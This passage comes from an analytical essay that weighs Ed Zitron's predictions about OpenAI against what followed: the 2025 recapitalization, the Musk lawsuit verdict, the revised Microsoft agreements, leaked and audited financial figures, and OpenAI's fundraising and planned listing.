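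According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His appeal looks unlikely to succeed, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

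### Was this the conversion he meant?

Zitron could reply that OpenAI never did what he called unlikely. It did not dissolve, and a nonprofit still formally controls it. Whether that defense works depends partly on how much control the nonprofit kept. The first two rows of the table follow a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
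|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It controls safety and security decisions and appoints the directors |
| Is there a cap on investors' returns? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial claim? | All profits above the cap, plus a share below it | Shares reportedly worth about $37.5 billion | 26 percent of the shares, plus the warrant |

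OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". His claim has some basis, because although a shareholder with 26 percent could normally be outvoted, the nonprofit's right to appoint the directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

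Critics answer that the nonprofit will find these powers hard to use. When the deal closed, every director of the company also sat on the nonprofit's board, and only Kolter served on the nonprofit's board alone. To remove the company's directors, the nonprofit's board members would have to dismiss themselves. The requirement for independent directors is also weaker than it sounds, because the company's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete questioned the independence of four of the board's eight members, including Altman. If those four didn't count as independent, only half of the board would be, short of the required majority.

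Whitmer's view lies between these positions. He considered the attorneys general's concessions important but described the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control as a "poignant loss" for the public. The table supports his view, since it shows that the nonprofit has more power than OpenAI offered it in December 2024 but considerably less than it had before.

If the nonprofit's control is now mostly a formality, OpenAI completed on time nearly all of the conversion Zitron had thought unlikely. His defense is stronger if the control is real, because OpenAI would then have met the deadline by doing something easier. But he had warned about the deadline because funding depended on it, and the nonprofit's remaining powers didn't stop OpenAI from removing the cap, issuing ordinary shares and receiving SoftBank's full investment.

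The May announcement had made this outcome much easier to predict. That month, *Obsolete* predicted that OpenAI would remove the caps and that investors would accept the revised plan without asking for their money back. In October it marked both predictions correct, citing SoftBank's approval as evidence for the second. It had also predicted that the nonprofit would receive only tens of billions of dollars, which it marked wrong.

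## How did Zitron read the recapitalization and the Microsoft deal?

In June 2025, Zitron called OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft the one big obstacle to conversion. The two companies replaced that agreement on 28 October, the day of the recapitalization, and Zitron covered the news in two short paragraphs of a newsletter on a wider subject. By then he was more concerned with whether OpenAI could pay for everything it had promised to buy than with whether it could convert.

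### What Microsoft got

Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published that day, it held about 27 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 percent. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after OpenAI reaches AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must now confirm it.

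Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing business ahead of any rival. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That is about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent.

Microsoft (2026) announced further changes in April 2026:

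| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Outside developers reach its models through Azure only; most other products can run on any cloud | Any cloud for all products |

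Muppidi and Holmes, in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, reported that OpenAI would have owed as much as $135 billion without the cap. Subtracting the $97 billion saving leaves $38 billion, the figure that the research firm PitchBook gives for the cap. According to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI cannot break even before its infrastructure bills peak without the cap.

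Naked Capitalism's *The Tangled OpenAI and Microsoft Alliance Frayed Under Pressure* (2026) summarized a June 2025 piece in which Zitron gave two possible explanations of Microsoft's motives. Nadella might have expected huge profits from OpenAI and wanted its intellectual property, or Microsoft might always have believed that OpenAI would fail and invested to get its technology and customers. The April 2026 terms fit the second explanation badly because Microsoft gave up its exclusive license, which a company waiting for OpenAI to fail would have wanted to keep.

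### Two paragraphs and no correction

Zitron covered the deal in two paragraphs of *Big Tech Needs $2 Trillion In AI Revenue By 2030*, published the same week. He quoted the announcement that OpenAI had "successfully converted to a more traditional corporate structure" and did not dispute it. He valued Microsoft's stake at $130 billion and wrote that Microsoft could gain more ownership as the company grew, but Microsoft listed no such right. The nonprofit received a $130 billion stake and a warrant for more shares, so he seems to have mixed up the two shareholders.

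Zitron's main point was about OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure. OpenAI had also promised $300 billion to Oracle, another cloud provider, and he wrote that it could not pay either company "even a tenth" of what it owed. A tenth of the Azure commitment is $25 billion, roughly the cash OpenAI held at the end of 2025. Three months later it had about $73 billion in cash and securities, more than a tenth of both contracts combined. Most of that money came from investors, though the dispute had been about whether they would provide it.

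In April 2025 Zitron had promised to explain in print any error he made. He did not mention his forecast about the deadline in the free part of this newsletter, or in his reports on OpenAI's finances from November 2025 and June 2026, although in the second report he referred in passing to 2025 as the year OpenAI converted. The closest he came to a correction was in *What Happens If OpenAI Dies*, from August 2026, where he conceded that he "might have underestimated its staying power" but added that nothing had changed about his larger thesis. He did not explain there why he had thought conversion unlikely or what he had misunderstood about it.

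### The Azure documents

In November 2025, after the deal, Zitron published figures from documents he had seen about OpenAI's dealings with Azure in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*. Inference is the computing needed to run a model and produce its answers, rather than to train it.

| Period | Inference spending on Azure | Revenue share received by Microsoft | Revenue this implies at 20 percent |
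|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $494 million | $2.47 billion |
| January to September 2025 | $8.67 billion | $866 million | $4.33 billion |

On these figures, inference alone cost OpenAI more than it earned. The implied revenue was also far below the $3.7 billion for 2024 and $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025 that the press had reported. Zitron called his revenue figures minimums and admitted that he could not reconcile them with the reported ones, but he wrote that he could not see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion it had projected for 2025. He made the same case in a *Better Offline* episode on 12 November.

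The revenue estimate was flawed because payments ran both ways. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* pointed out that Microsoft also gave OpenAI a share of what it earned from OpenAI's technology. ForkLog, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the leaked figures were net of Microsoft's payments. Dividing a net figure by 20 percent understates OpenAI's revenue. Zitron had warned that his figures might be missing some of these payments, but he still used the low result to question OpenAI's forecast.

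The audited accounts Zitron published in June 2026 settled the matter by showing 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. If his November estimate had been complete, OpenAI would have had to earn two-thirds of that in the last three months of the year. He reported the new figure without mentioning his earlier doubt.

His cost figures held up better. According to the accounts, OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025, more than enough to cover the $8.67 billion of inference he had found. But OpenAI classed only $6.05 billion of this as "cost of revenue", where one would expect inference for customers to appear, and $10.59 billion as research and development. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2 billion of inference as research and development. Some of that may have been research, since developers run their own models in experiments. Any of it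 that served customers would make OpenAI's products look cheaper to run than they are.

Zitron was less careful with a Microsoft filing from the same autumn. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, he inferred from it that OpenAI had lost $12 billion between July and September 2025, added his estimate of its revenue, and concluded that it had spent more than $15 billion in three months. That would be nearly half of the $34 billion in costs that OpenAI's accounts show for the full year. More likely, part of the loss involved no cash spending. The 2025 accounts include a $41.55 billion charge, which Tolomia linked to the conversion, for changes in the value of investors' convertible rights and warrants. When OpenAI's valuation rises, these become worth more, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

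### A larger bill

By 2026 Zitron's focus had shifted from the legal deadline to the many payments OpenAI had to make. Where's Your Ed At published *The Hater's Guide To OpenAI* in April, shortly after OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round. He called the company a "con" and argued that its largest costs had not yet arrived. The contracted revenue that Microsoft told shareholders it expected within twelve months had stayed flat for several quarters, so he inferred that OpenAI's $250 billion of extra Azure purchases had yet to begin. The inference is reasonable, though a multi-year contract could also start slowly by design.

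The new round also had conditions. Amazon would pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI went public or reached AGI, and SoftBank and Nvidia would pay their $60 billion in installments. As in 2025, OpenAI could not immediately spend the full headline amount.

Amazon paid the $35 billion in the summer of 2026, although OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor declared AGI. OpenAI's announcement had mentioned only "certain conditions", so the reported ones may have been wrong, or Amazon may have waived them. Zitron guessed in August that Amazon had paid because OpenAI was short of money, but his own figures make that doubtful. OpenAI had about $73 billion at the end of March, after a quarter in which its spending on training and running models exceeded its revenue by $6.4 billion. Salaries and marketing would add to that gap, but it would have had to be many times larger for OpenAI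 to run short by summer. Zitron suggested that OpenAI might have had to pay cloud companies in advance, which is possible, but he had no figures for such payments.

In the same article he estimated that OpenAI would have to pay at least $800 billion for computing by the end of 2030, including about $147 billion by the end of 2027. He concluded that it would need to raise between $100 billion and $200 billion "basically every year" until it made a profit. In April 2025 he had estimated that it needed $40 billion a year.

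The older figure has better support. Fortune (2025) reported that HSBC analysts expected OpenAI to be $207 billion short by 2030, or about $40 billion a year. According to Zitron, OpenAI projects that it will use up $51 billion of cash in 2029 and generate $39 billion in 2030. Those projections assume revenue of $284 billion in 2030, more than 20 times the 2025 figure. If revenue fell far short of that, the need for outside money would move back toward Zitron's estimate. But he reached that estimate mainly by adding up bills, and gave much less attention to how much of them revenue might cover.

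Zitron described three ways OpenAI might end, and labeled all of them speculation. Microsoft could absorb the company and cancel OpenAI's contracts with other cloud companies. OpenAI's backers could let it run out of money and blame Altman for the industry's losses. Or it could merge with its rival Anthropic, which he thought very unlikely. He declined to give a date, and joked that he knew how foolhardy it was to name one.

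### Could OpenAI keep raising money?

In April 2025, Zitron doubted that OpenAI could keep raising $40 billion a year even if it converted. So far he has been wrong. OpenAI's March 2026 round brought commitments of $122 billion, about three times what he had said it would need in a year, at a valuation of $852 billion. Some of the $122 billion was due later, but Amazon has now paid its full $50 billion, which alone exceeds his annual figure.

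Defenders of OpenAI can also point to its revenue, which more than tripled in 2025 and by August 2026 was reportedly running at close to $40 billion a year, based on its most recent weeks. Most of this comes from customers other than its backers. In April 2025, Where's Your Ed At had warned that $3 billion of the revenue forecast for that year appeared to be a commitment by SoftBank to buy OpenAI's products. SoftBank ended up paying $867 million and Microsoft $303 million, together about 9 percent of that year's revenue.

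The losses also look different when research spending is excluded. The AI research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI kept about 30 percent of its revenue from GPT-5 and related products after paying for the computing to run them.

After staff, marketing and other costs, but before research and Microsoft's share, OpenAI came close to breaking even. By a rough check against the audited accounts, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 without research and development, or 13 percent of revenue, instead of $20.9 billion. On this view, OpenAI loses money mostly because it is investing in future models. But it cannot stop investing without falling behind its competitors, and if it records some customer inference as research, the 13 percent figure is too low.

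Zitron argues that raising money does not prove a business is sound, especially when the money comes in tranches from companies that borrow it or expect to get it back. SoftBank took out a $40 billion loan to fund the $30 billion it promised in March. Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI computing and chips, so part of what they invest returns to them as sales. These three companies supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion raised.

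He is right that such investors are weak evidence of a healthy business, because they have reasons to support OpenAI that ordinary shareholders don't. But in April 2025 he had predicted that the money would not come, and borrowed money can still pay a cloud bill. His answer is more useful as a warning about later rounds. In August he noted that SoftBank had little room left to borrow, that Nvidia's chief executive had said its $30 billion investment would probably be its last, and that Amazon was spending more cash than it brought in.

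The next round has partly borne out that warning. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion in September, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time. One financial adviser said no wealthy clients had shown interest.

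Zitron had expected OpenAI to need new money within about three months of August, and it did seek some. He had asked why any sensible venture capitalist would invest at a valuation of close to $865 billion. Investors have now committed $11 billion at a valuation more than 40 percent higher, but that is only about a tenth of the minimum he thinks OpenAI must raise each year.

OpenAI now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Zitron thought a listing would go badly if Anthropic listed first, because investors would see both companies' losses. Anthropic listed in November 2026, raising more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. The lower price has made OpenAI's investors more cautious, but the sale showed that the stock market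 can supply an AI company with as much money as Zitron says OpenAI needs. Altman has said the old structure ruled out a listing, so OpenAI can attempt one only because it recapitalized.
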